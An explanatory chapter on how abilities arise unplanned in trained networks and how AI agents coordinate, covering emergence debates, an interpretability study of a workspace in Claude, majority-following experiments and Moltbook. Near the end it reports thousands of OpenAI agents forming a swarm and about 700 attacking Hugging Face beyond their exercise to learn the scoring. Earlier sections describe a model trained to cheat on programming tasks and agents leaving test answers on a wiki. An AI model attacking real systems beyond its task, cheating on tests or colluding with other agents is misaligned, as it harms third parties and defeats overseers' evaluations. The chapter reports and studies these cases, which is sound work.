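The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that lack of computing power was a much bigger obstacle to machine intelligence than lack of insight. He had argued this since the 1970s, and his 1998 article *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* estimated how much power was needed. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A computer program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs roughly 75,000 times as much as the part of the retina that does this work, so Moravec scaled up and rounded to about 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second for a whole brain.

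He expected cheap machines to reach this figure in the 2020s. Graphics cards sold for computer games passed 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second in 2022, so he was right about the hardware if one counts the simple arithmetic operations that neural networks use. He assumed in his estimate that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per gram as the retina, which nobody has established.

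A computer that could run a mind might still be much too slow to train one. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A machine with the computing power Moravec estimated for the brain would have needed about a century, so GPT-3's builders used thousands of chips at once.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, gave the best-known defence of relying on computing power in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). Looking back over seventy years of AI, he argued that researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. Chess programs won by searching enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. He found the same pattern in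 Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should build only the methods that can discover those contents. "Artificial Addition" draws nearly the opposite moral. In Sutton's view, the short principle describes how the machine learns, though what it learns may have no short description.

The robotics researcher Rodney Brooks replied within days that people had contributed far more than Sutton allowed. Networks that recognise pictures, for instance, apply the same detectors at every position because their designers knew that a cat looks the same wherever it appears. People also chose the data and often labelled it by hand. Sutton's history also leaves out the general methods that failed however much computing power they had, such as Friedberg's random changes to code, which would not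 have produced useful programs even on a much faster machine.

Language models do not fit Sutton's lesson neatly, as he has said. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn to imitate what people write instead of learning from the results of their own actions. Their success depends on computing power and a vast amount of human knowledge, both of which Hillis had expected to need.

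### Which claim survived

Yudkowsky has changed his mind about how far the method could go. In a 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that OpenAI's GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected this technology to become. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted", meaning that engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights but not the thinking that results. Yudkowsky now argues mainly that people cannot make such a system safe without understanding it, which does not rule out building one.

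The claim that people must understand intelligence before they can build it was wrong, unless "intelligence" means more than the ability to solve a wide range of problems. Trained networks can translate, write programs and prove theorems, and researchers can only partly explain how. Yudkowsky's complaint about the word "emergence" is still valid, because someone who says that an ability emerged during training has not explained why it appeared or predicted which ability will come next.

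Hillis's middle position has held up best, although he expected evolution to do what backpropagation ended up doing. The builders of neural networks needed to understand a few things well, including how to pass an error back through many layers and why predicting human text is useful training. They also face the difficulty Hillis described with his sorting programs. When a network behaves badly, they can retrain it, but they can seldom find the faulty part.

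## Abilities nobody programmed in trained networks, 2012–2026

Engineers do not write the contents of a trained network, so they have to test it to find out what it can do. Since 2012, researchers have repeatedly found detectors and skills in these networks that nobody programmed. They still disagree about how suddenly these abilities appear, whether anyone could have predicted them, and how much credit belongs to the people who set up the training.

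### Cats, reviews and arithmetic

Around 2011, most image-recognition programs learned from examples that people had labelled. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether a network could form a face detector without labels. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion adjustable connections to encode and then reconstruct each frame. A penalty on activity pushed the network to encode each frame using few of its units. Training took three days on 1,000 of Google's computers.

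The researchers then looked for the single unit whose activity best separated faces from other pictures. It was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. Because cats are common on YouTube, they also looked for a cat unit and found one that was right about 75% of the time, compared with the same 64.8% baseline. The *New York Times* reported the result in June 2012, and the cat unit became better known than the face unit.

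People contributed more than the story suggests, because the researchers used labelled test pictures to choose the best unit and its threshold. When they removed frames with faces from the training data, the best unit's accuracy on faces fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of a simple template. The network also set a record for sorting pictures into 22,000 categories. It got 15.8% right, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier program. The same design got 13.6% right when it learned from labelled pictures alone, so about two-thirds of the improvement did not depend on learning without labels.

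In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI reported a similar finding in text. They trained a network for about a month on four graphics processors to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. That unit alone could sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 together.

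When Radford and his colleagues fixed the unit at its positive setting, the network wrote reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at the negative setting it wrote complaints. The unit therefore affected what the network wrote as well as matching the reviewer's mood. The researchers had chosen product reviews because they wanted a network that represented opinions, so the main surprise was that a single unit held nearly all the relevant information. On reviews of local businesses, the network did slightly worse than a method that counts words and short phrases.

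GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, could perform a new task after being given a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given 50 worked sums, it correctly added all the two-digit numbers it was tested on, 80% of the three-digit numbers and 9% of the five-digit numbers. A version less than a tenth the size, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of the two-digit sums right. Tom Brown and his colleagues at OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers.

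OpenAI built GPT-3 partly to test its expectation that larger models would learn better from examples, but nobody had set out to teach it addition. Oddly, it did no better than chance when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, answering correctly 49.4% of the time. All three networks are now of historical interest, and much smaller models do arithmetic better than GPT-3 did.

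### Why predicting the next word requires other skills

A language model's error on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses the test sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". If a model can predict only that a number comes next, it might give "8" a probability of 10%, for an error of 2.3. If it also identifies the animal as a spider and has learned how many legs spiders have, it might give "8" a probability of 95%, which reduces the error to 0.05.

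Training therefore favours a model that can identify the spider, although nobody designed it to learn zoology. Similarly, a model can predict the total on a bill more reliably if it can add. Training encourages a skill only where predicting the text depends on it and no easier method works as well. A model can predict many common sentences from memory or grammar alone, so it tends to memorise phrases and learn grammar before it learns to reason.

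In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model's average error falls very regularly as the model grows. Each tenfold increase in computation cut the error by about 11%, provided the model's size and data grew in step. Some of the trends held over a range of more than ten million to one.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen drew a much bolder conclusion from these trends and from GPT-3 in "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020). He argued that once researchers have a type of network that keeps improving with size, they need only train larger versions on more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to reduce the remaining error. Gwern thought the last small reductions would matter most, since a model that has learned spelling, grammar and common facts can improve only by understanding what it reads.

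The hypothesis improves on the old idea that a network would think at some critical size, because it includes a procedure that makes better answers more likely. Papert had expected neural networks to scale badly, and Gwern was right that they would not. But he didn't say which abilities would appear at which size, so no particular gap in a model's abilities could have refuted him. Companies also stopped relying on size alone. From 2022 they trained models on people's ratings of their answers, and from 2024 they increasingly rewarded models for solving problems whose answers a computer could check. Nobody knows how capable larger models would have become without these additions.

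### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of tasks on which models scored near chance up to a certain size and then did much better. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, word unscrambling and answering questions in Persian among the examples. Another example was the word-meaning test that GPT-3 had failed. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much computation, scored above chance on it.

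Wei and his colleagues said that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. In the same year, Deep Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that dangerous abilities might therefore appear without warning. *Emergence* (2025), an overview of the subject across the sciences, connects Wei's paper to the physicist Philip Anderson's article "More Is Different", from which Wei and his colleagues took the idea that a change in quantity can produce a change in kind. It also reports that Wei's paper has more than 5,500 citations.

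Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring method creates many of the jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the scorer accepts it only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
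| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising a model's accuracy on each token from 50% to 80% adds only 11 points to its score, while the smaller improvement from 80% to 99% adds 79 points. A steady gain in accuracy will therefore look like a sudden new ability on a graph of scores against model size.

Schaeffer and his colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, performance improved steadily with model size. They also deliberately produced sudden jumps in image-processing networks by scoring them harshly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes exact-match scores jumping while the probabilities of individual tokens change smoothly.

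This explains many of the graphs, but it does not make the abilities easy to forecast. All-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, since a telephone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person. A measure that gives partial credit can show in hindsight that a model was improving all along, but a forecaster has to know in advance which measure to watch and what score will be enough. Small tests can also hide early improvement. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will score zero on a test of 100 questions about 90% of the time.

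Some jumps need another explanation. The word-meaning test, for example, requires only a yes or a no, not a string of ten correct tokens. Scoring could still exaggerate a change there, because a slight shift in probability can turn a no into a yes, but someone would have to show that this happened.

### Thresholds, lucky runs and parity

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their average error in predicting text rather than by size. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same error as a large one trained on less, and Du's team found that such models usually had similar abilities. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they observed that on certain tasks abilities appeared only once a model's error fell below a threshold, even when they scored performance on a continuous scale. They therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with lower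 error have it and models with higher error do not.

This lets forecasters predict when a model will reach a given error. But they can learn the threshold for a task only by watching some model cross it, so they cannot give advance warning of the first model to do so.

Chance also plays a part. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies at many points during training. The study covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each starting from different random weights. In one task, a model had to recognise that a sequence was repeating and supply the next item.

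Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied unpredictably from run to run. When a model learned it, the probability of the correct token rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Probability is a smooth measure, so scoring without partial credit cannot have created this jump.

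Baherwani and colleagues also cite experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed it completely, depending on their starting weights. Suppose that one run in ten succeeds at one size, five in ten at the next and nine in ten at the one after that. A company that does only one run at each size will see the ability appear suddenly, but the average over ten runs rises steadily. Wei and Schaeffer could therefore have been describing the same process. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that smooth measures remove some of the jumps but leave the split between successful and unsuccessful runs.

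Baherwani and colleagues traced the sudden learning to *attention*, the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. To continue a repeated sequence, the model has to find the previous occurrence of the current item and copy what followed it. Two of the attention units involved spread their weight almost evenly over the earlier text just before the jump, but concentrated it on the right places just after. When the researchers transplanted the attention patterns of up to 16 such units into a copy of the model from just before the jump, it recovered most of the missing ability.

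They then trained a small model on a form of parity, the problem that Minsky and Papert had used against the perceptron. The correct output depended on whether three particular bits out of 16 contained an odd number of ones. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, and a model that has found two of the right ones still does no better than chance, because the third can reverse the answer. Partial success therefore gives gradient descent almost no guidance. When the researchers biased the model's attention towards the correct bits, it learned smoothly and almost immediately.

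These experiments show that some abilities appear abruptly for reasons unrelated to scoring. The experiments used small models and simple skills, so they do not show that larger models learn to write programs or prove theorems in the same way.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell object to this use of the word "emergence" whether or not the jumps are real. In their 2025 paper they reserve it for cases in which a few new variables can replace a description of all the parts, as temperature and pressure replace the motions of the molecules in a gas. Researchers cannot tell from a high score on three-digit sums whether a network has found such variables or is using a huge collection of separate tricks, so they have to look inside the network. The addition by rotation that Neel Nanda and colleagues found in a small network fits this definition better than most of the abilities on Wei's list, though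 that network can do much less.

They also distinguish emergent abilities from emergent intelligence, which they describe as doing more with less. Someone who understands a general principle can solve many new problems with little effort, while a model that gains each new ability by growing larger may be doing more with more. This is a good reason to use the word "emergent" carefully, but models still acquired abilities their makers had not forecast.

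### Forecasting the error but missing the abilities

The average error is easy to forecast partly because it is an average. Suppose that one token in a million depends on a certain skill, and that a model which acquires the skill cuts its error on those tokens from 2.3 to 0.05. The average error over all tokens then falls by about 0.000002, too little to notice on a graph. Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the smooth curve of average error is the sum of many such drops. If so, the curve can be regular without showing which skills the model has acquired.

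OpenAI's engineers accurately predicted GPT-4's average error at the end of training from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing, according to the company's technical report (2023). They also predicted its success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth as much, but said that some other abilities remained hard to predict. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found that extra training on a task makes an ability appear in smaller models, which gives some advance notice of it. Their best forecasts extended only to models trained with about four times as much computing.

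Forecasters have made large errors in predicting AI test scores. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach by the end of June 2022. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, the best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7%, and the actual result was 50.3%. On a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. But they overestimated progress in recognising pictures altered to fool a network.

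Google's Minerva set the mathematics record, and its score depended on much more than its size. Google had further trained a large language model on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Minerva wrote out its reasoning, and Google took the most common answer from many attempts at each problem. With only one attempt per problem, Minerva scored 33.6%. The forecasters had therefore failed to predict both what engineers would do and what a network would learn.

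The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares the predictions of specialists with those of forecasters with excellent records, has found the same tendency. In its 2022 tournament, these forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the institute said recent test results suggested that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

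These misses are evidence that experts cannot yet predict when an ability will appear. They are weaker evidence that abilities arise without being planned, because the companies involved were trying hard to make their models good at mathematics.

### A workspace found inside a language model

Gurnee and his colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found structure inside a network that is probably the most elaborate example so far of organisation nobody designed. They began with *global workspace theory*, an account of the brain that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In this theory, many specialised processes run separately and without awareness, and a small shared workspace makes selected information available to all of them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers published on 6 July, contrasts the circuits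 that adjust a reader's posture without the reader noticing with a plan the reader can describe and think about.

At each layer, a language model has a long list of numbers for every token, which later layers read and update. The researchers used the same kind of slopes as backpropagation to calculate how a slight change in this list would affect the model's output at that point or later. They averaged the slopes over 1,000 texts to remove effects specific to any one text. The resulting tool, the *Jacobian lens*, gives a direction of change for each word in the model's vocabulary that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word. By comparing the model's current state with these directions, the researchers can list the words it is ready to produce, including many that never appear in its output.

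When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the sentence about the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. The researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step of this kind, the swap produced the appropriate new answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with a smaller model, Haiku 4.5.

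About 25 of these directions are active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal numbers. Much of the model's processing does not use them. After reading a Spanish passage, the model named Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. When the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", it named Victor Hugo, but it could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish. When they suppressed the most active directions across a wide band of layers, the model still did well on multiple-choice questions but failed almost every question that required an unstated intermediate step.

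The workspace was present before Anthropic trained the model to act as an assistant, so learning to predict text was enough to produce it. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) assesses the finding at Anthropic's invitation. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, note that neither the model's original design nor its training explicitly promoted a workspace. They think one appeared because it is useful for flexible planning. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, add that neither they nor Anthropic's team had expected these results.

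The lens shows only ideas that correspond to a single token, so it splits "prompt injection" into two, and it lists ideas without showing how they relate. Some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. In a broader test, they swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in 16 kinds of question, and got the appropriate answer in only 76 of 192 trials. They worked mainly with their own company's large models, though Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model that anyone can download, as part of the invited commentary.

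The likeness to a brain is also limited. The brain's workspace uses loops of neurons to keep information active, while signals in a language model travel only forwards as it produces each token. Butlin and his colleagues observe that the model has no clearly separate modules for a workspace to coordinate. Dehaene and Naccache wanted stronger evidence that an idea enters the model's workspace all at once, as it does in people. Anthropic's later experiments with ambiguous inputs provided some. Gurnee and his colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

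Still, Gurnee and his colleagues had more evidence than a resemblance, because when they altered the hidden step, the model's answer usually changed to match. Zipf inferred an intelligence from a pattern in word counts but had no way to test this by altering the supposed cause.

### What people choose when they grow a network

Yudkowsky and Soares's phrase "grown, not crafted" describes this workspace well, because Anthropic's engineers had to invent a tool to find it in their own company's model. Developers do choose the data, the measure of error, how the parts connect and the training that follows, and each choice affects the result. The phrase is therefore misleading only if it suggests that developers have little influence.

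Le and his colleagues' face detector became less accurate when they took faces out of the training data. Removing one type of layer from the network also cut its accuracy, from 81.7% to 78.5%. Radford's network developed a unit that tracked whether a product reviewer was happy, because that information makes the next character of the review easier to predict.

Later training matters too. Gurnee and colleagues compared how a model read the same message before and after its training as an assistant. In the message, a user says that 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, has taken away all his pain. The lens showed words such as "pain" before the training, and "unsafe" and "dangerous" after it. In another experiment, they trained Haiku 4.5 to discuss ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it on reports about software bugs that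 an AI agent had fabricated. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody asked it to reflect during the test.

But developers can choose every stage of a model's training and still may not foresee all the habits it develops. Gurnee and his colleagues also examined a model from an earlier experiment. Researchers had deliberately taught it about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then let it practise. It learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained directly. Further training made it behave well in conversation, but it continued to misbehave on programming tasks.

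The evidence since 2012 therefore most strongly supports the claim about grown intelligence, because these networks acquired methods that nobody had written. It also supports the claim about unplanned abilities, though in fewer cases than the excitement over emergence suggested. GPT-3's arithmetic counts as unplanned because OpenAI neither aimed for it nor forecast the model size at which it would appear. Researchers were trying to produce the face detector and the olympiad medals, so those do not count. The cat detector is borderline, since Le and his colleagues wanted detectors of that general kind but had not chosen cats.

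None of this evidence supports the claim about unintended intelligence, because engineers built every one of these networks to learn.

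## AI agents that organised themselves without instruction, 2026

In 2026, without being told to, groups of AI agents settled on a common choice in an experiment, appeared to found a religion on a website, and divided up work on their own message board. Journalists and researchers called much of this spontaneous. The word can have any of three meanings, and an event may fit one but not the others: the agents had no instruction to cooperate, their makers had not trained them to cooperate, or no person was steering them.

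### A choice between two letters

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia carried out the best-controlled experiments and reported them in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024). *Science Advances* published the paper in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

At the start of each run, half the agents in a group supported the letter *k* and half supported *z*. At each step, the computer picked one agent at random and showed it a list of all the others, under random names, with the letter each supported. The prompt used the phrase "your friends" for the others, and the agent was asked which opinion it wanted to support. It was not told to agree with anyone or offered a reward for doing so, and it did not remember earlier steps. The run ended when the group was unanimous or when agents had chosen an average of ten times each.

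The choice had to be meaningless, but the models strongly preferred "yes" to "no". They had slight preferences even between letters, so the researchers swapped the two letters at random during the run.

In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, but agents running on the weaker Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but didn't reach it in the time allowed.

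### The majority force

A single formula described nearly all the models. Let *m* be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is then

*P* = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1].

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the *majority force*, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. An agent picks either option with equal probability when β is 0, and always joins the majority, however small, when β is very large.

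Suppose that 30 of 50 agents support *k*, which is 60%, so *m* is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With a majority force of 0.5, the next agent chooses *k* with a probability of 55%, which is less than the current 60%, so the majority tends to shrink. With a majority force of 2, the probability is 69%, so the majority tends to grow. If all the agents chose at once in repeated rounds at this force, support for *k* would go from 60% to about 69%, then 82%, 93% and 97%, and would level off at 98%. The dividing line is a majority force of 1, below which any majority tends to fade away.

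Physicists use the same formula in a simple model of a ferromagnet, the kind of material in a fridge magnet. A strong majority force corresponds to a low temperature, at which the electrons line up, and a majority force of 1 corresponds to the critical temperature. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model he and his colleagues tested followed the formula, as Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. According to the preprint, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo fitted it badly and went slightly against the majority when the majority was small.

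### Why large groups failed to agree

A majority force above 1 produces a majority but may not produce unanimity. In the example with a majority force of 2, support levels off at 98%. In a group of 50, that leaves one dissenter on average, and the number will soon fall to zero by chance. In a group of 1,000, it leaves about 20, and the number will almost never fall to zero by chance.

For a group of *N* agents to agree quickly, the majority force β must exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of *N*. According to the formula, when nearly everyone agrees, an agent dissents with a probability of about *e*<sup>−2β</sup>. The expected number of dissenters is therefore *N* × *e*<sup>−2β</sup>, which falls to one when β is ½ ln *N*. The time to reach agreement grows slowly with group size when β is above that value, but exponentially when it is below, so that a large group will in practice never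 agree.

Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but for most models the force weakened as the list of other agents grew. The models counted long lists about as well as short ones, so miscounting does not explain the weakening. Each model's limit is the group size at which its majority force falls to the minimum required for a group of that size.

| Model | Largest group that could agree | Majority force needed at that size |
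|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | at least 1,000 | 3.5 |

De Marzo and colleagues started with a group of 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B, which was too many to reach agreement together. Whenever a group failed to agree, they divided it by the letter each agent supported and ran the process again. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree. One group of 25 agents agreed quickly.

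The highest figures are less certain than the others. The preprint reports a single run of GPT-4 Turbo with 1,000 agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's limit is unknown because its majority force was still well above the threshold in the largest group tested, which had 1,000 agents. All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

This critical size works the opposite way to the one proposed for communication networks, because agreement disappears when the group becomes too large.

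### Agreement without intelligence

More capable models generally reached agreement in larger groups, and De Marzo and colleagues compared this with the finding that primates with a larger neocortex live in larger groups. The University of Konstanz press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares the limit of 1,000 agents with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can keep up relationships with 150 to 200 others without rigid rules. This comparison is weak because Dunbar's number concerns lasting relationships, and the agents had none. A thousand people might also settle on *k* or *z* if they could all see a running count of the votes.

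A very short program that picks the more common letter would reach unanimity faster than any of the models, and the atoms in a cooling piece of iron would align magnetically faster too. De Marzo calls the result "a basic ingredient" of coordination. In an interview reported in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), he said the result has no bearing on whether agents can divide up work or reason about one another's intentions.

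The agreement was spontaneous in that nobody asked for it and no agent led it. But the list of other agents' choices was the only thing in the prompt that could guide a decision, so an agent could either follow it or choose more or less at random. The tendency to follow it must have come from training, since an untrained network produces only gibberish. The experiments do not show how much of that tendency came from human writing, which is full of people following crowds, and how much came from training the models to be agreeable assistants.

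The same tendency can make a group worse than its members. Dolan describes two follow-up preprints by De Marzo's group, neither yet peer-reviewed. In one, models judged the lengths of lines perfectly when asked alone, but began to give wrong answers when told that everyone else had chosen a different line. They conformed more often to "scientists" and "judges" than to "kids" and "chatbots". In the other, groups of 50 agents often settled on positions that the same models tended to reject individually. A few agents programmed never to change position could shift a whole group's position, and the shift persisted after the researchers removed them.

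Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, also studied groups of agents choosing between two words. According to a summary by their university, City St George's in London, larger groups became more predictable, until it was practically certain which word would win. This took from two to ten thousand agents, depending on the model and the words. When the words were "straight" and "gay", individual Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more moved towards "gay". Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this shift, which makes it a clear case of weak emergence. The result seems to conflict with De Marzo's finding that large groups cannot agree, probably because De Marzo and colleagues deliberately cancelled out the models' preferences, whereas Flint and colleagues studied how groups act on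 them.

### Moltbook and the reported awakening

In late January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents modelled on Reddit. A person installs an agent on a computer, usually with a free program called OpenClaw, and tells it to join. The agent can then post, comment and vote while people watch. By 2 February Moltbook claimed more than 1.5 million agents, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early analysis of the site. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) gives a later total of over two million.

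Some of the most popular posts were about whether the agents had experiences or only simulated them. A mock religion called Crustafarianism also spread, with doctrines about memory and identity. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that the agents were "self-organizing" and that he had recently seen nothing closer to a science-fiction takeoff. Elon Musk called the activity the very early stages of the singularity. Many readers took the posts as signs of an awakening, though neither man said that the agents were conscious.

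Doubts followed within days. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a 6 February article in *MIT Technology Review* headlined "Moltbook Was Peak AI Theater" and a *New York Post* report that posts about an AI takeover in 2047 looked like a prank by people. The security company Wiz had found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, and that the site had no way to check whether an account belonged to an agent.

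*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. OpenClaw starts an agent up at regular intervals, so an agent left to itself tends to post at a steady rhythm, while a person who gives it orders interrupts that rhythm. The study measured how irregular the posting was with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours give a value of 0, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give 1.3. The talk of AI consciousness had started with accounts that showed clear signs of human involvement.

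The timing of posts can show that somebody probably intervened, but not what that person typed. An owner may have dictated a post word for word or only told the agent to write something interesting. Posting on a regular schedule doesn't prove that an agent is acting independently either, because it may be playing a character its owner described. *Let There Be Claws* concludes that public records alone cannot show how much of the religion came from people and how much from agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* follows the site's own description in treating every participant as an agent, which is hard to defend given the lack of checks.

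The conversations were mostly shallow, whoever started them. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, collected 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments by 27,269 agents over nine days. They report that agents developed forms of government, economies and organised religion within three to five days. But 88.8% of the comments were shallow, and only 4.1% of the connections between agents were mutual. The agents that talked most about consciousness interacted least with others. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, 93.8% of comments by agents judged to be acting on their own replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other almost never commented on its posts in return. Such exchanges were 23 times rarer than in human social networks.

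*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that short chains of contacts linked most of the agents on the site, as in human networks, but that there was little sustained exchange between them. Its author allows that agents might have a kind of social life that measures designed for people would miss. This is possible, but someone would have to describe that social life before anyone could look for it. A simpler explanation is that language models were trained on many discussion forums and a lot of science fiction about machines becoming conscious, so when asked to post on a forum for machines, they write what such a forum would probably contain.

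Moltbook was valuable whether or not its agents had awakened. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of the site, cites a *Reuters* report of 10 March that Meta had bought it.

### A message board in July and a German wiki

Moltbook was built for AI agents to talk to one another, but they mostly did not engage with what the others said. In July 2026, OpenAI was running thousands of agents on cybersecurity exercises and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them began to use a shared message board that they had improvised, and roughly 700 joined a real attack, beyond the exercise, on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

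Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices, which makes their report the best outside account, though they worked from OpenAI's records. They concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the exercise was scored. The agents were therefore still pursuing something close to their assigned task rather than an unrelated purpose of their own.

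The agents did much more than agree on a letter. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how they formed teams without prompting, divided the work and called themselves a "collective" or a "swarm". Some gave up their own chances of success to help the others. The psychologist Michael Morris compares them to a tribe in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (2026). He distinguishes a swarm, whose members react to their neighbours as ants do, from a group with shared norms and a memory of its past. The agents agreed on commands for acting together, created badges to identify genuine members, and discussed how others would later judge them.

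Morris is right that this goes beyond what ants do. He also writes that the agents were becoming conscious of themselves as a community, and that their culture emerged spontaneously, in the same steps as human culture. The records show only that the agents wrote about themselves as a group. They had also learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who already had voting, badges and self-sacrifice, which human beings had to invent without a model to copy.

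Understanding AI points out that the agents were mostly clones of one another. When one copy of a model proposes a plan, the other copies are likely to find it sensible, because they would have proposed something similar. A group of 1,200 copies is therefore much easier to organise than 1,200 strangers, but its agreement is weaker evidence that the plan is good.

Similar traffic had appeared earlier in the year on DSE Wiki, a German website about 25 years old that anyone could edit. Gulf News reports that it had received only about ten edits in two decades before automated accounts began to fill it on 11 May. Some apparently belonged to agents that were taking timed web-search tests and left answers for other agents to find. Ants coordinate in a similar way by leaving chemical traces, so this case resembles a swarm more than a tribe. The edits stopped around 22 June.

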